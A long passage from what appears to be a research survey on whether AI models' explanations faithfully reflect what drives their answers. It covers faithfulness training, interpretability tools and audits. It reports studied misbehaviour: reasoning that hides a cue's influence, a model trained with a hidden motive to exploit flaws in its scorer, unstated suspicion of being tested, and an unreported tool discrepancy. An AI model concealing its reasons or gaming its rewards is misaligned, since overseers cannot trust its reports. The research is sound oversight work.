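Most errors remained, and even with explanations the predictors were wrong about nearly one case in five. Randomness in the reference model's answers explains only a small part of this. For the largest Gemma model, the explanations produced a gain of 35%, while an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have achieved 91%.

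The model's stated confidence is a weak indicator of which explanations are helpful. Explanations given with high confidence raised the predictors' accuracy by 12 points, and those given with low confidence raised it by 4 or 5, although models rarely reported low confidence. Oddly, confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

### Training on changed cases

Faithfulness may already improve as a by-product of ordinary training. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly published family of models, released copies from successive stages of training. The gain stayed flat or fell while the models learned to continue text, then rose as the developers trained them to act as assistants, reaching 34% in the largest version. This is one family of models, but it raises the question of how much training could improve faithfulness if researchers aimed for it directly.

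Researchers can also improve explanations without altering the model. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly revises an explanation, and the prompt that elicits it, so that contradicting the explanation shifts the model's answer as much as possible. Training is more ambitious because it aims to make the model's first explanation faithful.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method. They add a cue to a question, such as the professor's opinion, and run the model both with and without it. A second language model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue. It must predict what the model answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if

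simulator's prediction = model's actual answer to the changed question

When the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it states the cue's influence and the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model is allowed to keep following cues, as long as its reasoning discloses this.

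One test question described a woman who ate a doughnut that her husband had been saving for his breakfast, and asked whether this was really such a big deal. The user added that they thought the answer was no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b said yes when that remark was left out. When it was included, the model said no, both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning noted the user's view but presented the verdict as its own moral judgement. After training, it deferred openly, first arguing that the act was inconsiderate and then writing, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

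On a set of logic problems, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%. The trained simulator wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the answers the cue had not changed. Across four datasets, training improved a score that combines detecting changed answers and avoiding false alarms by 31 to 48 points. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but training beat the best set of instructions by 25 points.

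The improvement extended to cues and datasets that weren't in the training data, but it hardly extended to cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. In that experiment, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer and only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

The method also helped much less when the changed question was an ordinary related one, for example with "most" replaced by "least", raising the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that rise came from the answers becoming more consistent, which made them easier to predict without reading the reasoning. Training on cues didn't improve results on these related questions, or the reverse, so a model that learned to admit the influence of a professor's opinion didn't learn to explain its answers in general.

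### Rewarding disclosure of a planted factor

Cheah and colleagues trained models' after-the-fact explanations using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens those that earn more reward. In their example, a model reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and is asked why Jordan did this. It might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but inserting the word "secretly" could change its answer to a wish to take credit. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

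They measured success as the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. For inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for a Llama model and 0.40 for a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The skill carried over well to new datasets, with scores as high as 0.69, but poorly to other kinds of factor. On phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the Llama model trained on inserted words scored 0.18, and the Qwen model showed no comparable effect. Training on the phrases didn't help either model with inserted words.

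In the same study, the researchers trained other copies of the models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies learned to recognise influential words about as well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But when asked to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the model may still be able to report the influence when asked directly.

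### Matching the words that mattered

Researchers know what to look for when they plant a factor in a question, but most real answers depend on the question's ordinary words. Admoni and colleagues therefore used attribution methods such as LIME to score how much each word contributed to the model's answer and, separately, to its explanation. They then measured how closely the two rankings of words agreed. When a model chose "windy" in answer to a question about sails, its best explanation drew on the same words as the choice, while its worst drew on a mention of calm seas.

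For each question, the model wrote five explanations, and the researchers paired the one that agreed most with the answer's ranking with the one that agreed least. They used preference training, which makes the better explanation in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Training only on the best explanations, without the worse ones for contrast, reduced agreement.

The gains were consistent but small. On a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of each five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. The paper reports these as improvements of 13% and 57%, which sound larger because the starting values were low. On two other sets of questions, the trained models' agreement was about 10% to 14% higher than before training. But training on LIME scores did little to improve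 agreement measured with a different attribution method, and training on that method's scores did little to improve agreement measured with LIME.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

When a model's description of its behavior doesn't match what it does, training can change either the description or the behavior. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They started with a Llama model that said it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but wrote an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers when a user asked for one. They had the model state a rule for a type of request and respond to an actual request of that type, and rewarded it when the rule and the response agreed.

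When they trained only the stated rules, the rules became more accurate. Another model used the rules to predict refusals, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%. In a separate experiment that allowed an exact check, the researchers taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for a hundred named coins, each with its own bias, and asked it to state the biases. For coins it had never had to describe in training, its statements accounted for 64% of the variation in its actual flips, up from 24%. This was close to the result for a model trained on the true biases of many more coins.

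Training only the responses left the model's rules in place and made it obey them more often. Its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial rise in refusals of harmless ones. People who give reasons commit themselves to acting on them, and this kind of training supplies some of that commitment, which model explanations usually lack. A bank might well prefer a model that follows its stated rules. But the training makes later decisions match a rule, so someone who has already been refused a loan would not learn why from it.

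### Whether models learn to satisfy the measure

All of these methods reward a proxy for faithfulness, and a model might raise its score without becoming more faithful. The simplest ways would be to report every possible influence or none. Hase and Potts count false reports of influence as failures. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so either strategy would earn half the reward and a correlation of zero. They also found that their models hadn't started copying large parts of the question to make sure they mentioned the right word. The explanations did become shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as irrelevant. The researchers interpret this as caution, but acknowledge that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

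A model could also adjust its answers until they fit its explanations. Hase and Potts tested for this with a second simulator that was given the answers but not the reasoning. That simulator's accuracy on questions with cues stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from the reasoning. Cheah and colleagues address this possibility less well. Before training, they labelled which insertions changed each model's answers, and they never updated those labels. They concede that some of the gain may come from the models' answers changing to match the labels.

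Admoni and colleagues deny that their training exploits quirks of a particular attribution method, because a second measure of agreement, which they hadn't trained on, also improved. But that measure uses the same attribution scores, so it can't settle whether the scores track what influenced the answer. This doubt is more serious because two attribution methods picked the same explanation as the best about 20% of the time, which is what chance would produce with five explanations to choose from. A model trained to score well under one method has therefore learned something that doesn't count as an improvement when the other method scores the same explanations.

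The hardest version of the objection is that a model that passes honestly might have learned only general patterns, such as that users' opinions tend to sway it, without consulting anything about the case at hand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this with a much broader set of behaviours in *Would this change your answer?*. They had an AI system search responses to real user prompts for anything unexpected, then test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

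They then trained models on tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether such an edit would change their response. The training carried over to new behaviours, a different source of prompts and planted cues, none of which were in the training data. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered yes to nearly every question about whether removing a user's opinion would change its verdict on a personal dispute. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and in 9% of those where it didn't. It did less well on exam questions with planted hints, wrongly answering yes in 53% of cases.

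But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the models were using information available only to them. A different model, trained on the same data about the first one, predicted its behaviour equally well. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction, but in a narrower test with planted hints. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcripts but had no such training, was about as accurate as the trained models on the new behaviours. If a model has learned its own habits the way an outsider could, its reports can still be true and useful, and they deserve the same trust as a good outsider's predictions. They may go out of date when further training changes the habits.

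The researchers also trained models to write full explanations of the unexpected behaviours, which is closer to what users ask for. A very large Qwen model became better at recognising when a planted cue had determined its answer, but the small one didn't. On new behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the response were often wrong.

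## The case for having experts explain the model

Researchers had to edit prompts and rerun the model to learn which of the trained explanations were wrong. Supporters of expert explanation conclude that the people who run such tests, or who measure what happens inside the network, should tell everyone else why a model gave its answer.

### One sum, two accounts

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That method does give 95, but the network had used a different one.

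The network added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the network didn't have to carry a digit.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes such routes hard to see. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that imitates its computation with many more units, called features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew these contributions as a diagram called an attribution graph. To learn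 what the features in the addition graph stood for, they plotted each one's activity on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid of points, and one for a rough total appears as a diagonal band.

The graph describes the substitute, so at first it was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph implied. They also found the last-digit features active in texts that required the same addition without presenting it as a sum, so the pattern wasn't limited to one prompt.

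Claude's explanation was a sound justification for its answer, but it did not accurately describe how Claude reached that answer. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and separately learned to do sums internally. In their example, Claude answered without a chain of thought. A model that wrote out the carrying first might well have used it to reach the answer.

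### An argument from biology

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue on philosophical grounds that researchers should study a complex trained network as they would an organism. Engineers choose the network's layers and training procedure, but its working parts form during training without anyone planning them. Biologists divide an organism's behaviour into functions, look for the parts that perform them, interfere with those parts and revise their account. Mechanistic interpretability applies the same strategy to networks.

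Most other explanation tools explain only one narrow aspect of a single decision, such as which part of the input mattered. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the fruit. A tool that highlights the label shows where the mistake came from but doesn't explain why the model relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. That finding explained the mistake and predicted similar ones with other labelled objects. The same weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner, but ordinary reliability testing had not revealed it in CLIP, and developers can't test every possible input.

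Chris Olah and colleagues' longest example is a group of units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the group through the network's first five layers, where it involves about 50,000 parameters. They used artificial images that varied in fill and colour to rule out the rival hypothesis that the units recognised particular curved objects. Then one of them built a curve detector by hand, setting each connection according to their explanation. It responded to test images much as the original did, which would have been very unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

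Kästner and Crook also argue that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. They think only mechanistic work can make that belief true for complex AI systems. This is a good reason to want experts, but it doesn't show that the experts already understand enough. The curve detector is a small part of an image classifier far simpler than today's language models, and Kästner and Crook concede that their approach may take much more time and labour than the alternatives.

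Elton (2020) had earlier made the opposite recommendation in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*. Elton doubted that people could give mechanistic explanations of networks trained on messy real-world data, and proposed systems that give a reason with every decision. But Elton wouldn't accept those reasons without evidence. Two published systems for classifying lung nodules reported visual attributes, such as roundness, alongside each diagnosis, but their developers had not shown that the diagnosis depended on those attributes. Elton proposed measuring how closely the diagnosis and the attributes were each related to the same activations. An expert would have to do this, so even this proposal relies on outside study.

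### Five points of comparison

| | Self-explanation | Expert explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the explainer can observe | The conversation so far, and perhaps something of the model's own activations | The model's answers to many altered prompts and, with enough access, its activations, weights and training data |
| Evidence | None beyond the text, until someone tests it | Recorded tests, ideally with controls |
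| Repeating the test | Anyone can ask again, but the explanation may change | Possible if others can obtain the same model, code and settings |
| Responsibility for errors | Falls on the developer or the organisation using the model | Falls on named people and their employer |
| Fit to the listener | Immediate, at any level of detail, with follow-up questions | Slow, and usually written for specialists |

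How much more an expert can observe depends on their access to the model. The analyst in the loan example only had to resubmit an application with a different postcode, but the Anthropic researchers needed access to the network itself to find the two addition routes.

A model's explanation of itself can have as much evidence behind it as an expert's. If the bank's model had given the postcode as its reason, and the analyst had then changed the postcode and seen the refusals fall, that explanation would be as well supported as if the analyst had thought of the postcode first.

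Experts don't always meet the standard of repeatability either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cites recent calls for the field to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. It also lists false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks.

A court or regulator can cross-examine an expert who gets something wrong, and the expert can publish a correction and may lose professional standing. None of this applies to a model, so a bank that passes on a model's false explanation of itself is accountable for the error.

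Self-explanations are easier to fit to the listener. A rejected loan applicant can ask a model to define a term, shorten its answer or switch to Spanish, and she would learn little from an attribution graph. But a model that changes its wording to please her may also change the reasons it gives. One solution is to have an expert establish what caused the decision, then have the model or a loan officer explain it to her.

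### Where experts fall short

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, understanding the graph took hours of human effort. A bank that refuses hundreds of applicants a day couldn't afford this analysis for each one, but it could pay for a study of how the model treats applicants in general.

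Such a study may not stay valid for long. Elton describes a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When researchers retrained the same design on the same data from a different random starting point, it was just as accurate, but the visualizations used to interpret its decisions differed significantly. An expert's account of one version of a language model may likewise not apply to the next.

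Experts also choose which prompts to study, what to call the features they find and which results to publish. Elton complains that papers often present a few cases, sometimes hand-picked, and don't summarize how the method performed on the whole test set. More than one causal account may fit the same network, and readers usually see only the one the researchers preferred.

Another problem is that usually only the developer of a commercial model can examine its network. Anthropic's employees wrote the addition study, and they have an interest in people thinking the company understands its products well. They did publish an example of Claude misdescribing its own arithmetic, which is some evidence of candour, but outsiders can't tell what the company left out.

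*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can justify a scientific conclusion if it is true within limits that the explainer states and tests. Oh compares models with human experts, who often make good decisions and then rationalize them. People accept an expert's judgement because of the expert's record, without demanding a full account of how they reached it.

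The comparison supports only part of Oh's conclusion. A doctor's record is evidence that her diagnoses are right, but not that she describes her own reasoning correctly. Likewise, a model's record justifies relying on its answers but is little evidence that its explanations are correct. The requirement to state limits and test within them is more useful. The account of 36 + 59 leaves out many small contributions to the answer, yet it predicted what would happen when the researchers suppressed particular features. Oh excludes generative models, the class that includes language models, so each explanation of a language model would need its own evidence.

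### Explaining the answer without explaining the model

Some experts study a model's answer without studying the model itself. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The conjecture was that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions.

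Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A mathematician can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place. She would then know that the conjecture is false without knowing what computation in Fable led to the example. Tao also noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, but learning how Fable did find it would require studying the model.

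That gap doesn't weaken the mathematics, because the counterexample can be checked on its own. But showing that a loan refusal was financially sensible doesn't settle whether the model discriminated.

### Translating activations into text

A newer method combines the two kinds of explanation by having a language model write the text while researchers choose which activations it describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. If it succeeds, the paragraphs must have contained most of the information in the activation.

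Training reduces the reconstruction error, or loss:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that text. The bars and the square mean subtracting R(z) from h entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. The reconstructor learns from comparisons between its output and the true activations, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error.

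This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a passage. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

They report success as the share of variance explained:

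variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The preparation alone gave 0.3 to 0.4. Full training gave 0.6 to 0.8, which left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

To test whether the text described something that affected the model's output, the researchers used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the scaled difference between the two results to the model's activation at that point. The model then tended to rhyme with "mouse" or "house",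 but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalized, odd answers became more common. However, the original behaviour depended on fine details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service, so an outside expert would have trouble repeating the test.

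### Finding causes and auditing models

The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Four more conversations, each involving a different language, followed the same pattern. The verbalizer's text led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which only insiders could search.

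In a case similar to the addition example, a user asked Opus to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran.

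Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a harder test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit supposed flaws in the system that automatically scored its answers. This led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to discover the motive. Without the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other tools, so although the new method helped, the agent still failed most of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that when agents could search the early training text, which described the supposed flaws, an ordinary search worked well and the new method gave no benefit.

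Anthropic has also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons.

An auditor can't practically examine every token of a conversation longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens from each response. In one safety test, this sampling detected suspicion less often than the model stated it outright.

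### Fluent text with false details

The verbalizer also confabulates. In the couplet experiment it referred to "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common, and training didn't make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the verbalizer's text for several neighbouring tokens. They derived these rules from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. It isn't known whether the rules also hold for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims auditors most need.

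A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabelling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "approve" for "refuse" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstructed activations and the score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a human reader every time.

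Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code in their system, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which the score did not distinguish plausible from implausible text. Zhang and Turner prepared one autoencoder on implausible explanations, and it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the standard version. A language model judged 0.7% of that autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version, and both rates are very low.

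Denamganaï then tested what a reader could learn from the verbalizer's text. A language model had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set in which the others differed by one or two false claims. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% is a perfect result, the text scored 12% for a small Qwen model and about 25% for a small Gemma model. The conversation itself scored over 90%. The text was much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, so it conveyed the topic but lost most of the details.

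Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and established the true cause by running each question without the hint. The activations contained some of this information, since a simple classifier trained on them ranked a hint-driven answer above another answer 72% to 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But none of the 1,095 texts the verbalizers generated mentioned a hint. The experiment covered two small open models, one autoencoder for each and a single position just before the answer, so text from other positions might have mentioned one.

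### Activation oracles and their blind spots

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about a model's activations. Its developers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know, and an auditor can then ask it any question about a new activation. This is more convenient than reading general descriptions that may not cover the right topic, but a question can also lead the oracle to guess a plausible answer.

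*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied whether anyone could tell the guesses from the correct answers. The researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and asked four oracles to name the word from the activations. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. Their own confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote 100 on essentially every sample, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

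Two other measures of confidence worked better. If the auditor can list the possible answers, she can have the oracle score each one. This raised accuracy for all four oracles, in one case from 22% to 59%, and the more confident half of the answers were right at least 90% of the time. If she can't list them, as when she is looking for an unknown motive, her position is harder, but she can still ask the same question twenty times and see how often the answers agree.

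Training an oracle on the particular model under audit can make it worse at detecting what that model hides, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained oracles on activations from models that each hid one of five words. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model hiding that same word named it only 35% of the time, while oracles trained on models hiding other words averaged 71%.

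A simple classifier could still detect the information inside the failing oracles. Undoing the effects of training in some of their middle layers made the hidden word more probable again, which suggests that they had learned not to report it. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Even so, an auditor should test a specialised oracle on secrets she already knows before taking its failure to report a secret as evidence that there is none.

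*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for invented details. The system first reconstructs the passage that produced the activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so an auditor can tell whether a mistake came from the reconstruction or from the answering. Training rewards reconstructions that preserve the main idea, details, names and numbers.

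On short passages processed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new system scored 0.62 out of 1 on such questions, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. It also invented patients' names much less often on clinical summaries. But training raised the share of heavily repetitive reconstructions from under 2% to 37%. The approach also makes errors easier to catch mainly by limiting the task to recovering the input. An auditor usually has the prompt already, and an accurate copy of it wouldn't help her find out why the model refused the loan.

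## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

If the bank's model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the loan officer can read text that may have helped produce the refusal. An explanation written after the decision can't have helped produce it. Few researchers deny that a chain of thought can influence an answer, but they disagree about how often it does and how much else influences the answer without appearing in the text.

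### Influence and omission

Suppose the model writes that the repayments would take up 45% of the applicant's income, that this is too much, and that the bank should refuse. To test whether this text influenced the decision, an analyst could change 45% to 15%, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still refuses. This test wouldn't show whether the text omits another influence, such as the postcode. To check that, she has to change the postcode, as before, and see whether the reasoning mentioned it.

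A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The postcode could affect the decision through the text, by leading the model to overestimate the applicant's living costs and so arrive at the figure of 45%, which would lead to the refusal. Every sentence of the reasoning would then have mattered, but a reader would not learn that the postcode had influenced it. Researchers use "faithful" for both properties, so one paper can report that a model's reasoning is mostly faithful and another that it mostly isn't, without contradiction.

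### Editing the reasoning and watching the answer

To measure influence, researchers run the model on a question and save its reasoning and answer. They alter a step in the reasoning, place the altered version in the model's input as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue to an answer. The step's influence is the probability of the original answer with the original step minus its probability with the altered one, the same subtraction as for the postcode.

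The meaning of the result depends on how researchers alter the reasoning. If they cut it off halfway and the answer stays the same, the answer didn't depend on the second half. If they insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, either the answer didn't depend on that step or the model corrected for the mistake. If they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and the answer changes, something other than the meaning affected the answer.

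In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by stopping their written reasoning early or putting errors into it. They found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied widely by task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models in that study could often reach the correct answer despite these changes.

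Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind, *RFEval*. They had OpenAI's o3 write subtly flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. They inserted it at the start of 12 openly available models' reasoning and let each model continue. They scored only the problems on which the flawed reasoning contradicted the model's own conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would show nothing.

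A model had to meet three conditions to count as faithful on a problem. Its original reasoning and answer had to agree. After the insertion, its output had to remain coherent, by either following the flawed reasoning or pointing out the error. Finally, the insertion had to change the model's final answer or the conclusion of its reasoning.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failed because the output stopped being coherent after the inserted flaw, and fewer failed because the reasoning had no influence. In one kind of incoherence, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction, the flawed reasoning points to one answer and the model gives another without explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss models often abandoned the flawed reasoning as soon as they began to write, while Qwen and DeepSeek models more often did so near the end.

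The test penalises models that catch mistakes. Under the paper's formula, a model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original answer also fails, because its conclusion hasn't changed, although most users would welcome that behaviour. The results by area are consistent with this. Faithfulness averaged 24% in code and 28% in mathematics, where a model must correct a wrong step to reach the right answer. It averaged 70% in law, where a model can defend more than one conclusion.

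Scores for individual models ranged from 26% to 73%. Training explained some of the differences, but model size didn't. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%. Reinforcement learning of this kind mainly rewards a correct final answer in the right format, so a model isn't penalized for abandoning its stated reasoning without saying so.

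### Swapping activations instead of words

When editing a written step changes the answer, the model may be reacting to the contradiction between that step and the rest of what it has written. To avoid this problem, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text unchanged and altered the model's activations where it states a step. They call a step load-bearing if the change carries through to the answer.

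Their puzzles consist of facts about invented words. To solve one, a model follows a chain of two to six facts and writes down the result of each step. Suppose the second step should give "Grunkum". The researchers change one fact so that this step gives a different word, run the model on the changed puzzle and record the activations at that word. They then return to the original puzzle and insert those activations where the model wrote "Grunkum". If the activations carry the step's result, the final answer should change to the word that follows from the changed fact. Merely disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce that word.

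The model names in the table give the number of parameters in billions.

| Steps that changed the answer as predicted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | 88% | 68% |
| Swapping activations | 77% | 55% |
| Swapping activations, two-step puzzles only | 75–79% | 68% |
| Swapping activations, six-step puzzles only | 75–79% | 30% |

For the larger model, swapping activations at random positions produced the predicted answer only 11% of the time. Changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced it 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much effect as the facts they were based on. This is good evidence that written steps can help produce the answer, but the experiment covered only two small models from one family, on artificial puzzles. It also included only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which excluded more than half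 of the smaller model's runs.

Text editing gave higher scores for both models. For the larger model, the gap was widest on the two-step puzzles, at about 20 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that people should treat text-editing scores as upper bounds. The activation scores may be too low, because the original word is still in the text and the layers before the swap still process it.

### Whether the last steps matter

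Steps near the end of a chain may matter less than earlier ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured how much confidence the model lost:

loss = (confidence with original reasoning − confidence with corrupted reasoning) / confidence with original reasoning

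Confidence here is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic and school arithmetic. The most influential step usually came 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and they report that later steps contributed little or even interfered.

The pattern did not hold for two of the three models on the logic problems, where the last step was the most influential. Corrupting a late step may also have little effect because the earlier steps, which the researchers left intact, had already determined the answer. The ending would then be redundant, but the reasoning as a whole would still have produced the answer.

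The three models also differed greatly on the same logic problems. Corrupting a step lowered DeepSeek-Coder's confidence by 84% on average and Llama's by 21%. Google's Gemma answered 99% of the problems correctly but became about 52% more confident when the researchers corrupted its reasoning, so it apparently didn't need the text to reach these answers.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal features of five open models in cases like this, where the answer is the same with or without written reasoning. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. Removing the features common to both lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing other features did. The researchers count this as evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning engages the concepts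 that drive the answer. But they could have gotten the same result if the text merely accompanied a computation that the model could complete anyway. In a case study, they also found that the reasoning didn't always mention the influential concepts.

### Planted hints

The standard way to test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer is to plant a cue or hint in the prompt. The test dates from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which built biases into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases changed models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

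In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, and others were more troubling, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

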